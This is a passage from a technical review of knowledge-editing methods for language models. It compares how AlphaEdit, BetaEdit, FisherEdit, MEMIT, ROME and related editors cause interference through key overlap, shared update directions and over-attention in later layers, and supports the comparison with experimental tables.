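| MEMIT | 85.3 | 74.5 | 87.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 90.3 | 96.6 | 89.0 |

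BetaEdit restores the penalty on changes at protected keys and extends the projector to cover earlier edits. Without the restored penalty, success fell to zero in Qwen3 and Llama-3. This is better evidence for the overlap account than AlphaEdit's original results, because the penalty acts directly on the change at protected keys. But it isn't decisive, because the penalty also makes updates smaller, and success in the same two models also fell to zero when BetaEdit kept the penalty but did not extend the projector.

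Eskandar and colleagues instead look for unused directions in the weight matrix. In Llama-3 8B, $W$ maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so at least 10,240 directions produce no output. Their editor, LOKI, confines its updates to these directions and needs no sample of protected keys. They prove, under some assumptions, that these directions include every direction unused by the training keys. But a key can also have a large component in a direction that $W$ maps to zero, and that component starts to affect the output once an edit writes to that direction. LOKI therefore does not guarantee that an edit avoids other subjects' keys, though it may work well for other reasons.

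### Editing with the projector switched off

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines which component of AlphaEdit protects the model. It first finds that the default projector for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is almost identical to the identity matrix. The projector removes only the directions whose eigenvalues are above the cut-off, and these number a few dozen out of 14,336, well under 1%.

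The projector may still have a large effect, because it removes the directions that keys use most. In the toy case, removing one heavily used direction cuts the total change from 25.25 to 1. The effect depends on how much of the overlap lies in those few dozen directions, which the matrix entries don't show.

The ablation by Yang and colleagues is more informative. They switched off the projector, kept the penalty on update size, and made about 1,000 sequential edits. Over most of the range of $\gamma$, edit success, success on paraphrases and accuracy on neighbouring facts were nearly the same with and without the projector.

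Their other experiments don't rule out a modest effect. In one, they replace their own penalty with a uniform one, which is equivalent to running AlphaEdit without its projector. The table compares the scores, in percentages, with those of AlphaEdit at the same $\gamma$.

| Editor | $\gamma$ | New facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1 | 99.79 | 90.15 | 73.25 |
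| AlphaEdit | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| No projector | 0.001 | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
| FisherEdit | 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |

At $\gamma = 0.001$, the projector adds 2.7 points to the score on neighbouring facts. That gain is small compared with the damage from editing, but it is most of FisherEdit's 3.5-point lead over the version with no projector. These scores come from single runs, and the order of the edits affects them. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the edits in three further runs, FisherEdit's score on neighbouring facts averaged 73.9, almost two points below the figure in the table.

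The penalty on update size had a far larger effect. With the projector fixed, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.00001 to 10 raised all three scores from collapse to near their best. At the lowest setting, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on. At 0.0001, their size spiked occasionally, and at 0.001 and above it stayed bounded.

Regularisation mainly serves to keep the updates stable, although Yang and colleagues conclude that it is the main setting to adjust. Once the updates are stable, its exact value matters little. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points in Llama-3, 0.4 in Olmo-3 and 1.6 in Qwen2.5.

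The penalty is consistent with the overlap explanation, because limiting the size of an update reduces the harm from whatever overlap remains. Overlap may also explain why the updates grow so large. If a new edit's key lies close to the keys of earlier edits, only a small component of it is orthogonal to them. An update that leaves the earlier edits unchanged can use only that component. If the component is a tenth of the key's length, the update must be ten times as large as for an unrelated key.

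None of this refutes the overlap account, because the projector barely changes the overlap that matters for neighbouring facts. Suppose the editor averages $C$ over the keys, and one key in a thousand has a component of length 1 along some direction that the others don't use. The eigenvalue for that direction is about 0.001, well below the cut-off, so the projector still allows edits along it. Directions for features that only a few subjects share, such as being a landmark in Paris, would mostly fall below the cut-off too. An edit to a fact about the Eiffel Tower could therefore change the model's output about the Louvre, with or without the projector.

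### What a stricter projector gives up

A lower cut-off makes the projector remove more directions, so it should be a stronger test. When Yang and colleagues lowered it, accuracy on neighbouring facts rose but success on edits and their paraphrases fell sharply, and no setting improved one without worsening the other.

The single-fact formula explains the loss of edit success. A projected edit delivers the share

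$$\frac{\|Pk_e\|^2}{\gamma + \|Pk_e\|^2}$$

of its residual. When the squared length of the projected key has fallen to $\gamma$, the edit delivers only half, and when it has fallen to a ninth of $\gamma$, a tenth. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the same explanation for edits that fail because their keys lie largely in heavily used directions. So the loss of edit success suggests that edited and protected keys use the same directions. This is hardly surprising, because the same layer produces both, and a typical key has most of its length where the eigenvalues are largest. But it does mean that an editor can't separate the two sets of keys simply by choosing a better cut-off. It leaves open whether the keys share directions because of crowding or because of common features.

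The gain on neighbouring facts is harder to interpret. Weaker edits disturb other keys less even if the overlap stays the same, so editors that write little generally score well on this measure. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3, GRACE, which stores edits outside the weights, had the best score on neighbouring facts (78.1%) and the worst on new facts (21.8%). To show that removing overlap prevents damage, researchers would have to vary the projector while adjusting $\gamma$ so that every edit still delivered the same share of its residual. They could then check whether the facts with the largest remaining overlap, $k_e^TPk_j$, were the ones that changed.

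### Weighting each parameter by its effect on the output

Yang and colleagues conclude that an editor should protect individual parameters instead of whole directions. Their method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and replaces the uniform penalty on update size with

$$\gamma \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weight $W_{ij}$, measured on 1,000 questions from MMLU. Changing a weight therefore incurs a larger penalty when the loss is more sensitive to it. Estimating $F_{ij}$ for the weights takes about 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's covariance and projector.

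The justification begins with the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the edit, which measures how much the two distributions differ. For a small update, the constant and linear terms of its expansion vanish. The remaining quadratic term depends on the Fisher information matrix, which has one entry for every pair of weights. For a weight matrix with 59 million weights, the Fisher matrix has over three quadrillion entries, so Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal.

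A diagonal penalty discards the off-diagonal terms, which contain the information that determines overlap. Suppose an edit adds $r^Tk$ times the residual to the output for key $k$, and $k = (1, 1)$. With $r = (1, -1)$, the two contributions cancel and the output doesn't change. With $r = (1, 1)$, they add up, and the squared change is 4 times the squared length of the residual. If every output matters equally, a diagonal penalty is the same for both edits because it doesn't account for whether changes to different weights cancel or reinforce each other.

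FisherEdit also depends on keys more than its description suggests. At a single token, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is the gradient for output $i$ multiplied by the activation of hidden unit $j$, which is one coordinate of the key. A weight therefore counts as important if its hidden unit is often strongly active and its output affects the prediction. For a single edit, row $i$ of the update is

$$\frac{\delta_i\,(D_i^{-1}k_e)^T}{\gamma + k_e^T D_i^{-1} k_e}$$

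where $D_i$ is the diagonal matrix formed from row $i$ of $F$. This has the form of the ROME update, with a separate diagonal matrix for each output in place of $C$. If all outputs mattered equally, $D_i$ would be proportional to the diagonal of $C$. In the three-key example, an exact edit to the first fact would then affect the other two just as it does with the identity matrix. The approximation would be better if hidden units were active independently of one another.

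The result Kwon and colleagues proved about exact edits also limits what weighting the outputs can achieve. If $F_{ij}$ is the product of an output factor and a hidden-unit factor, the output factor cancels when the edit hits its target exactly. It has an effect only when the edit falls short of its target, and then FisherEdit writes less to the more sensitive outputs. In CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues approximate the curvature of the loss by such a product but keep the correlations between hidden units, which retains the information about overlap. However, their editor brings back a hard cut-off between the directions it blocks and those it allows.

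The Fisher weights carry useful information, since replacing them with random numbers lowered all three scores. When Yang and colleagues set only the largest 1% of the weights in each layer to that layer's median, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 1.7 points, about half of FisherEdit's advantage over a uniform penalty. The weights stayed fairly stable over 1,000 edits, and re-estimating them after each batch did not help.

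But FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit isn't mainly where the reasoning predicts. Over the three shuffled runs, the two methods were level on neighbouring facts (73.9% against 73.8%), while FisherEdit scored 2.5 points higher on paraphrases. FisherEdit also kept its scores on six tests of general ability, while AlphaEdit's fell on programming and graduate-level science. Some of those tests are multiple-choice exams like the MMLU questions used to compute $F$, so the choice of text may explain part of that difference.

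FisherEdit's largest gain in preserving other knowledge came on the ripple-effects benchmark, which tests other facts about the edited subject. In Olmo-3, it preserved 42.3% of these facts, against 33.4% for AlphaEdit. In one example, an edit changed the occupation of a man named John Masly to "unemployed". After FisherEdit, the model still gave his gender as male, but after AlphaEdit it answered "unknown" for both his occupation and his gender. Less key overlap probably doesn't explain this gain, because both facts use the same key when the prompt opens with his name. FisherEdit may have done better because it wrote less to sensitive outputs, or because it left the model in better condition overall.

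## Directions shared across entities and repeated edits

A single edit shifts the values of most other facts only slightly, so the damage from a long series of edits depends on how these small shifts combine. A shared direction is a component that the keys, target values or updates of many unrelated facts have in common. Repeated edits push along this direction, and their effects add up. Chance overlaps differ in sign from one edit to the next, so their effects partly cancel. An overlap specific to one pair, such as the last token shared by Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, affects only that pair.

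### How the shifts add up

Suppose an editor writes $T$ facts to one layer. Let $p_t$ be the whitened overlap of edit $t$ with some other key $k_j$, and $\delta_t$ the edit's residual. The value at $k_j$ then moves by the sum of all the $p_t\,\delta_t$. To separate the shared part from the rest, write each overlap as the average over the series plus a deviation, $p_t = \bar p + p'_t$, and each residual likewise, $\delta_t = \bar\delta + \delta'_t$. Multiplying out gives four sums. Two of them contain only one kind of deviation, and deviations from an average add up to zero, which leaves

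$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\,\delta_t = T\,\bar p\,\bar\delta + \sum_{t=1}^{T} p'_t\,\delta'_t$$

The first term grows in proportion to the number of edits, but only if both averages are nonzero. The second term grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ if overlaps and residuals vary independently of each other.

If the overlaps and residuals vary together, the second term can grow linearly too. Suppose a series contains many edits that move landmarks out of Paris, and the keys for these edits overlap positively with the key for the Louvre. The other edits could have slightly negative overlaps that bring the average to zero. Each Paris edit would still lower the score of "Paris" for the Louvre, and the other edits would not undo this because their residuals concern other cities.

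In GPT-2 XL, the typical change per edit is 1/80 of the residual. The table assumes that all residuals have the same length and shows the total shift after a series of edits as a multiple of that length.

| Number of edits | Shifts in the same direction | Independent shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.40 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 1.25 |

Hu and colleagues claim that interference grows linearly with the number of edits. Their measurements do not support this, because the overlaps they found cluster around zero. If overlaps average exactly zero and vary independently of the residuals, the length of the total shift after $T$ edits grows as $\sqrt T$, and only its square grows linearly. But the average could differ slightly from zero without this being visible on a histogram. If it were 1/800, a tenth of the typical overlap, and the residuals all pointed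 the same way, the linear part of the shift would be as large as the random part after 100 edits. So the claim could be true, but testing it requires the residuals as well as the overlaps.

The covariance $C$ also limits how large an average overlap can be. Consider a group that makes up a fraction $f$ of the $N$ keys in $C$. The matrix $K^TC^{-1}K$, which contains the numerators of all the overlaps, is a projection and so cannot lengthen a vector. It follows that the group's entries in this matrix add up to at most $fN$. Dividing by the $(fN)^2$ pairs, and then by the average leverage $d_k/N$, gives an average overlap within the group of at most about

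$$\frac{1}{f\,d_k}$$

For a direction that all keys share, this is 1/6,400 in GPT-2 XL. Even perfectly aligned residuals would need 6,400 edits to add up to one full residual, as many as independent shifts need. The average overlap can reach 1/80 only in groups of at most 1/80 of the keys. The least-squares correction therefore works well for directions common to all text and less well for those common to a small class of tokens. The last tokens of the names that people edit may well be such a class. Fine-tuning and editors that use the identity matrix have no such limit, because both depend on the plain dot product between keys.

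### Subtracting the average from each update

Some recent editors remain usable after tens of thousands of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a step shared by two such editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit. Both start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which serves as the residual. They subtract the gradient's running average over all edits so far and divide by its running standard deviation. They then solve a least-squares problem with a penalty on update size to turn the result into a weight change.

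To see why the average matters, write the gradient for edit $t$ as $g_t = \mu + \zeta_t$, where $\mu$ is the average and $\zeta_t$ is specific to the edit. The similarity of two updates is proportional to the dot product of their gradients:

$$g_t^T g_s = \|\mu\|^2 + \mu^T\zeta_s + \zeta_t^T\mu + \zeta_t^T\zeta_s$$

The last three terms average to zero over unrelated edits, leaving $\|\mu\|^2$. So without the subtraction, every pair of updates shares a direction unless $\mu$ is zero or their keys are orthogonal. Subtracting the estimate of $\mu$ leaves only the estimation error, and Ma and colleagues prove that the shared part of the update shrinks with that error. Their proof assumes that the gradients' distribution changes less and less as editing goes on. It also does not rule out interference between edits whose specific parts are related, as in the Paris example.

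The second half of a long series of edits succeeded more often when it followed the first half than when editing started halfway. This surprising result fits the theory, since earlier edits give the editor a better estimate of the average, which apparently outweighs the damage they do.

The direct test is much weaker. Ma and colleagues removed the normalisation from their editor, StableEdit, then used it to make about 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B. They call the result a dramatic collapse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

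| Version | New facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 39.14 | 38.21 | 41.62 |
| Full StableEdit | 78.90 | 72.57 | 47.36 |
| Without normalisation | 39.13 | 38.18 | 41.61 |

Without normalisation, the edited model's scores are within 0.03 points of the unedited model's. The edits failed to change the model, so the test cannot show that a shared direction damages it. The updates were probably too small. Normalisation divides the gradients by their spread, which was about 0.01 or less in any direction in the models examined. This division makes the updates far larger, and StableEdit's learning rate of one millionth depends on it. Normalisation also includes a subtraction, and the test removed both steps together, although only the subtraction is relevant to shared directions.

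The angles between updates are better evidence because they don't depend on the updates' size. In GPT-J, consecutive updates had a cosine similarity close to zero with normalisation and far from zero without it. Unnormalised updates therefore seem to share a direction, though this doesn't establish that the direction causes the damage.

A shared direction can even raise test scores. On the FEVER dataset, where the model gives a verdict on factual claims, Mistral-7B's accuracy on claims unrelated to the edits rose from 1.98% to 84.29% after 20,000 edits with UltraEdit. The model presumably learned to reply to any claim with a verdict in the expected form, which is a change common to all prompts, since it can hardly have learned facts that the edits did not contain.

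### Keeping the keys of earlier edits

A covariance that an editor computes before the first edit goes out of date in two ways. It lacks the keys of the facts written since, and in editors that write to several layers, changes in the lower layers alter the keys in the higher ones. The usual remedy for the missing keys is to add each edited fact's key to the protected set. MEMIT's update for fact $t$ then becomes

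$$\Delta_t = \delta_t k_t^T\Big(k_t k_t^T + \sum_{s<t} k_s k_s^T + \lambda C\Big)^{-1}$$

where $C$ is an average over the sampled keys. By the standard formula for the inverse after a rank-one change, including one earlier key $k_s$ divides the new edit's effect on that key by about $1 + k_s^TC^{-1}k_s/\lambda$. In Llama-3 8B, $k_s^TC^{-1}k_s$ averages 14,336 over the sampled keys, and MEMIT's usual $\lambda$ is 15,000. The effect therefore falls to about half. If 100 earlier edits had used the same key, it would fall to about one hundredth. So keeping the history gives the strongest protection to the directions that edits use most often.

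*BetaEdit* compares series of single CounterFact edits with and without the earlier keys. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the new answer was the model's first choice.

| Model | 300 edits, without | 300 edits, with | 2,000 edits, without | 2,000 edits, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.4 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 97.1 |
| GPT-J | 96.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79.7 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 95.6 |

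Including the earlier keys also preserved general knowledge. After 2,000 edits, Llama-3 scored 59.8 on the MMLU exam with those keys and 10.0 without them. This benefit is less obvious than the effect on the edited facts, because the added keys do not come from exam questions.

*BetaEdit* proves that the accumulated weight change is smaller when the editor keeps the earlier keys. These keys make each new update less similar to the previous ones, so the updates reinforce each other less. To exclude edits that reverse each other, the theorem assumes that no two updates have a negative inner product. This assumption is strong because about half of all pairs of independent updates would have a negative inner product, and the resulting cancellation keeps their sum small. The theorem therefore covers only series in which updates never oppose each other, where any similarity accumulates. It also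 concerns only the size of the weight change, and the link between that size and wrong answers rests on experiments.

*BetaEdit* tested whether any stronger restraint on the updates would have helped as much. It tried three alternatives on Llama-3, which were doubling $\lambda$ to 30,000, replacing the earlier keys with those of randomly chosen subjects, and deleting the small entries of each update. All three slowed the growth of the weight change somewhat but noticeably reduced editing success. The random keys are the most informative control because they also come from the last tokens of subjects, so they contain whatever all such keys have in common. Since they were a poor substitute, much of the benefit must come from protecting the particular keys that earlier edits used.

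Keeping the keys from earlier edits helps less when every edit needs the same direction, because protecting that direction obstructs the next edit. This happens when an editor writes at the prompt's last token instead of the subject's. After 300 such edits to Llama-3, keeping the earlier keys had roughly doubled the success rate from 26.3%, but it did not prevent the later collapse.

None of this deals with how edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones. *BetaEdit* recomputes its projector every 1,000 edits, but it uses the original Wikipedia keys and the recorded keys of past edits. If five layers are edited, the same text may by then produce somewhat different keys in the upper four.

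### Residuals that point the same way

Shifts at another key can add up only if the residuals have a direction in common. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* states a related result about whole updates. If two edits have residuals $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ and multiply them by the row vectors $w_a^T$ and $w_b^T$, then the inner product of the updates is

$$\langle \Delta_a, \Delta_b\rangle_F = (\delta_a^T\delta_b)\,(w_a^T w_b)$$

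Orthogonal residuals therefore give orthogonal updates, however similar the keys are. Each edit still disturbs other facts, but the shifts are at right angles to each other, so 100 shifts of equal length add up to 10 times the length of one, instead of the 100 times they would reach if they all pointed the same way.

An editor usually computes residuals one at a time, so it cannot easily make them orthogonal. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of each residual's entries. This pushes the less useful entries towards zero, so two residuals are less likely to have large entries in the same positions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average absolute dot product between residuals fell from 541 to 251, over 500,000 pairs drawn from 2,000 CounterFact facts. The loss on the new answers rose slightly, from 0.0152 to 0.0161.

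The penalty reduced side effects. After an editor using it had written all 2,000 facts in one batch, the model kept its original first choice on 70.0% of unrelated prompts, compared with 41.9% for ordinary MEMIT. The model also generated 99.9% of the new answers correctly, up from 92.3%. With AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL, the same penalty raised agreement on unrelated prompts from 60.5% to 75.4%.

These gains may come partly from shorter residuals, not just from less similar directions. A penalty that shrinks small entries shortens the residuals, which also lowers their dot products. Shorter residuals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the largest entries kept their size and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* reports that shrinking all entries more strongly made editing worse.

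### Removing the shared direction after fine-tuning

The most direct causal test comes from fine-tuning. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies why a model that learns new facts suddenly stops recalling old ones, and why it later recalls some of the old facts again without further training on them.

They begin with a small memory in which every key combines a unit vector $\mu$ common to all facts with a random unit vector $e_i$ of its own:

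$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The dot product of two keys is $\alpha$ plus chance terms of order $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. When the model trains on $n$ new facts, the $\alpha$ term shifts the internal state of every old fact in proportion to $\alpha$ times the average error on the new facts. The chance terms add up like a random walk, to a shift of about $1/\sqrt{nd}$ times the typical size of an error. In the simulations, where $\alpha = 0.5$ and $n = d = 128$, the shift from $\alpha$ is larger if the average error is more than about 1/64 of the typical error, which requires only a slight tendency for the errors to point the same way.

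The errors are similar across entities when the new answers have something in common. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on fictitious biographies of two groups of people. They split the possible hometowns, employers and other attributes into two halves and gave each group answers from a different half. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second half. Recall of the first group's facts fell to 12%, but for 86% of those facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers from its own half. Fine-tuning had raised the scores of answers from the second half for everyone. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing suddenly.

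Palit and colleagues then tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B. From the CounterFact facts that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, they chose 422 whose answers did not appear in the prompt. With the wording used in this test, the model initially recalled 87% of them. They fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts, either about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or about real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

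At several points in training, the researchers used singular value decomposition to split the total change in each of 112 weight matrices into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered by size. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction. They subtracted the largest part of each matrix's change from that matrix, tested the model, and restored the weights before training continued. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one matrix of the same size. The table gives the percentage of facts the model recalled, with 250 people in the invented set.

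| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random control | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

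Removing one direction from each matrix brought back most of the lost facts, so the model had still been storing them. The removed direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change.

The removal also reduced the number of new facts the model could recall, so it may simply have undone some of the training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the altered model with a version from earlier in training that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the facts about products, the altered model recalled 88% of the old facts and the earlier version recalled 73%, a difference that undoing training can't explain.

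The random control is a weaker test than it looks, because a random matrix hardly affects any particular key and so was unlikely to raise or lower recall. Removing the second-largest direction instead would have tested more strictly whether the largest one is special.

The shared direction also accounts for only part of the forgetting. In the small memory, removing it at every training step prevented the sudden collapse, but after 5,000 steps recall of the old facts was 45%, compared with 51% without the removal. Changes specific to individual facts had caused a slow loss that the removal did not prevent.

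All of this concerns fine-tuning, and there are two reasons to expect a weaker effect from closed-form edits. First, the covariance in a closed-form editor would suppress much of the common part $\alpha$, which acts at full strength in fine-tuning. Second, the new answers in Palit and colleagues' experiments came from a restricted set, whereas a typical series of CounterFact edits covers many relations, so its residuals may largely cancel. Removing the shared direction from the accumulated updates of ROME or MEMIT in the same way would be easy, and would show how much of their damage it causes.

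### Direction or sheer size?

A simpler explanation for collapse is that the accumulated update becomes so large that it overwhelms the original weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that the norm of one edited matrix in GPT-J rose from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, which leaves the original weights as a tiny part of the total. Yang and colleagues' finding that a penalty on update size provides most of AlphaEdit's protection also fits this explanation.

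The effects of size and shared directions are hard to separate, however, because updates that share directions add up to a larger total. The squared norm of a sum of updates is the sum of their squared norms plus twice the inner product of each pair. The norm of the sum of $T$ equal-sized updates would therefore grow as $\sqrt T$ if they were orthogonal and as $T$ if they were aligned. Between 2,000 and 10,000 edits, the norm in GPT-J rose by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.2 for orthogonal updates and 5 for aligned ones. This suggests some alignment, but individual updates may also have grown, since an editor probably needs larger residuals to make a damaged model produce the target answer.

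To test whether the direction of a change matters when its size is fixed, Zhang and colleagues split the weight matrices of Llama-3 8B into components by singular value decomposition. When they kept only the largest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model retained about 62.6% of its performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They then divided all the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the total sum, and added random changes of equal norm to the input directions of one group at a time. Changes to the groups with the largest singular values did severe damage, while changes to those with the smallest did little or none.

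Size alone therefore can't predict the damage. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a group of large singular values contains fewer directions, so a change of the same norm is more concentrated there. Keys may also have larger components along those directions. In the least-squares account, the harm from an update $\Delta$ depends on $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^T)$, which is large when the update acts on directions where keys have large components. The result may therefore be another consequence of key overlap rather than a separate mechanism.

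Zhang and colleagues argue that repeated edits cause collapse by damaging these dominant directions. During 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3, made in 20 rounds of 100, the leading singular directions gradually rotated until they were nearly orthogonal to their original orientations. Editing success and GLUE scores fell over the same period.

The timing does not clearly support damage to these directions as the cause. Performance began to fall rapidly after round 10, but the similarity between the old and new dominant parts of the matrix dropped sharply only after about round 15. The measure also can't distinguish a damaged direction from one that is no longer dominant because a larger update was added. Suppose a matrix multiplies three axes by 10, 5 and 0, and an edit adds 20 along the third. The leading direction is now the third axis, at right angles to the old one, but inputs along the first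 two axes give the same outputs as before. When the norm grows two-hundredfold, as in GPT-J, something like this would happen whether or not the old mappings had changed.

Stronger evidence comes from an intervention, their add-on REVIVE, which works with existing editing methods and deletes every part of an update that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, REVIVE raised MEMIT's editing success from 62.3% to 95.6% and its neighbourhood score from 48.1% to 62.2%, still below the 89.7% measured before editing. Across the editing methods tested, models with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance, whereas editing with MEMIT alone had removed nearly all of it after 3,000 edits.

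But REVIVE also kept the updates small. In GPT-J, the norm after 10,000 edits was 163 with REVIVE and 20,947 without it. Keeping the keys of earlier edits also affects both the direction and the size of updates, so neither remedy shows which made the difference. The fine-tuning test separates them better, because most of the old facts returned even though about 85% of the squared size of the weight change remained. A comparable test for closed-form editors would scale up REVIVE's updates until their total norm matched MEMIT's. If the model still worked, size alone could not be what destroys it.

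## How an edit disturbs later layers

Closed-form editors limit how far the edited layer's output moves, but the model's answer also depends on later layers, which respond strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others.

### Sensitive and insensitive directions

Let $\epsilon$ be a small shift in the edited layer's output on some prompt. The margin between the right answer and a competitor changes by about $g^T\epsilon$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to that output. This gradient takes in everything the later layers do. An edit shifts another subject's value by $p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta$, so that subject's margin changes by about

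$$p(k_e, k_j)\; g_j^T \delta$$

The earlier formula for the margin used the difference between two answer vectors instead of $g_j$ because it assumed that the model computes its answers directly from the edited layer's output.

Suppose the output has two dimensions, the margin is 1 and its gradient is $g = (10, 0.1)$. A shift of −0.2 along the first axis lowers the margin by 2 and changes the answer, while the same shift along the second axis lowers it by only 0.02. Both shifts add the same squared error, 0.04, to the least-squares objective. Kwon and colleagues proved that weighting the two axes differently would not change an exact edit with fixed targets, so the Fisher weights that Yang and colleagues use help here only when an edit is inexact.

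The editor chose the residual to make the later layers produce the new answer. When the edit also adds part of it to another subject's representation, it will often shift that subject's answer toward the new one, especially if the prompt is about the same relation.

Attention, MLPs and normalisation in the later layers all read the shifted residual stream. Attention computes two vectors from the stream at the subject's position. One helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that position, and the other holds the information they copy from it. The first matrix of each later MLP turns the altered stream into altered keys, so the MLP returns different values even though its own weights are unchanged. The normalisation before each module rescales the stream to a standard length, so a large shift also shrinks everything else the stream carries.

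The size of a change to the residual stream is a poor guide to its effect even one or two layers later. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026), a study of how attention comes to concentrate on a few tokens, changed the stream in GPT-OSS by 2.5% of its length just before layer 11. Similar changes made one and two layers earlier had grown to 3.0% and 3.5% by the time they reached layer 11. But the layers in between had also rotated them, so that their cosine similarities with the change made just before layer 11 were about 0.81 and 0.65, and their effect on layer 11 collapsed or changed sign.

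### Later attention copies the edit

An edit can interfere with knowledge about another subject even when the two subjects' keys don't overlap. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, edited 1,683 facts one at a time and tested the models on prompts that mention the edited subject. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, one test is to ask for the tower's colour. Another is to state that the tower is in New York and then ask where the Louvre is. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the edit's new object. The restrained versions use a remedy explained below.

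| Editor | Neighbour alone | Neighbour after the edited fact | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 82.4 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| ROME | 80.3 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| ROME, restrained | 80.9 | 49.4 | 27.8 |
| MEMIT | 81.4 | 38.0 | 25.8 |
| MEMIT, restrained | 81.4 | 47.4 | 34.7 |

The last column is not very surprising, because all facts about a subject can share one key and so receive the full new value. The Louvre test involves a different subject, and ROME lowers the score by only 2 points when the prompt leaves out the Eiffel Tower, but by almost 32 when the prompt mentions it. When the tower is mentioned, its position carries the full residual, and attention can copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the Louvre's city. An editor would still cause this error even if it perfectly protected every other subject's key. The standard neighbourhood test can't detect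 the error because its prompts don't mention the edited subject.

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model and replaced some of its internal outputs with those of the edited model. Replacing the MLP outputs of six adjacent layers near the edit lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 percentage points. Replacing the attention outputs of six middle-to-upper layers at the last token lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The full edit lowered it by 5.26 points. The first two drops add up to more than 5.26 points because they come from stages of one process, in which the edited MLP writes a signal that later attention passes on.

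Attention consists of parallel units called heads, each of which divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The more the edit changed how the heads divided their attention, the more probable the wrong answer was, with correlations of 0.49 in the Louvre test and 0.62 in the test on other facts about the subject. The change in the heads whose attention to the edited subject shifted the most was a better predictor of the error than the total change over all heads.

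A correlation could arise because stronger edits change both attention and answers, so Wang and colleagues also ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% in one test and by 90% in the other. This is direct evidence that changed attention causes many of these errors.

Wang and colleagues' remedy changes how the editor computes the target value. Gradient descent normally looks for any value that makes the new answer likely, including one that attracts far more attention to the subject. They add a penalty for heads that attend to the subject more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. With the penalty, ROME still succeeded on 99.8% of edits, although success on paraphrases fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. Penalising only these heads worked better than penalising all heads. But the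 score on other facts about the subject was still more than 50 points below its original level, so either over-attention explains only part of the damage or the penalty only partly suppresses over-attention.

### Is the old fact suppressed or overwritten?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT edits succeed because of over-attention. They trained a single mask to make the old answers more likely than the new ones again across 3,000 different ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, while removing few weights and changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. The mask sets some entries of the edited matrix to zero, which removes their original values along with the edit's changes.

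The resulting mask removed 10% of the matrix. On edits it had not been trained on, the model again ranked the old answer above the edited one in 82% of cases, and its top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77%. Masks also reversed 79% of unseen ROME edits in Llama-3.2 3B and 68% in Qwen2.5 7B, where the mask had to remove 15.3% of the weights. Masking 4.5% of a single edited layer reversed 74% of MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL.

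Holmov and colleagues measured how much each module adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP's contribution rose 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55, and attention's contribution jumped in the layers above. In Llama-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, but attention contributed much more in layers 19 to 21. The MLPs' contributions changed much less beyond the edited layer. Applying the mask removed attention's extra contribution.

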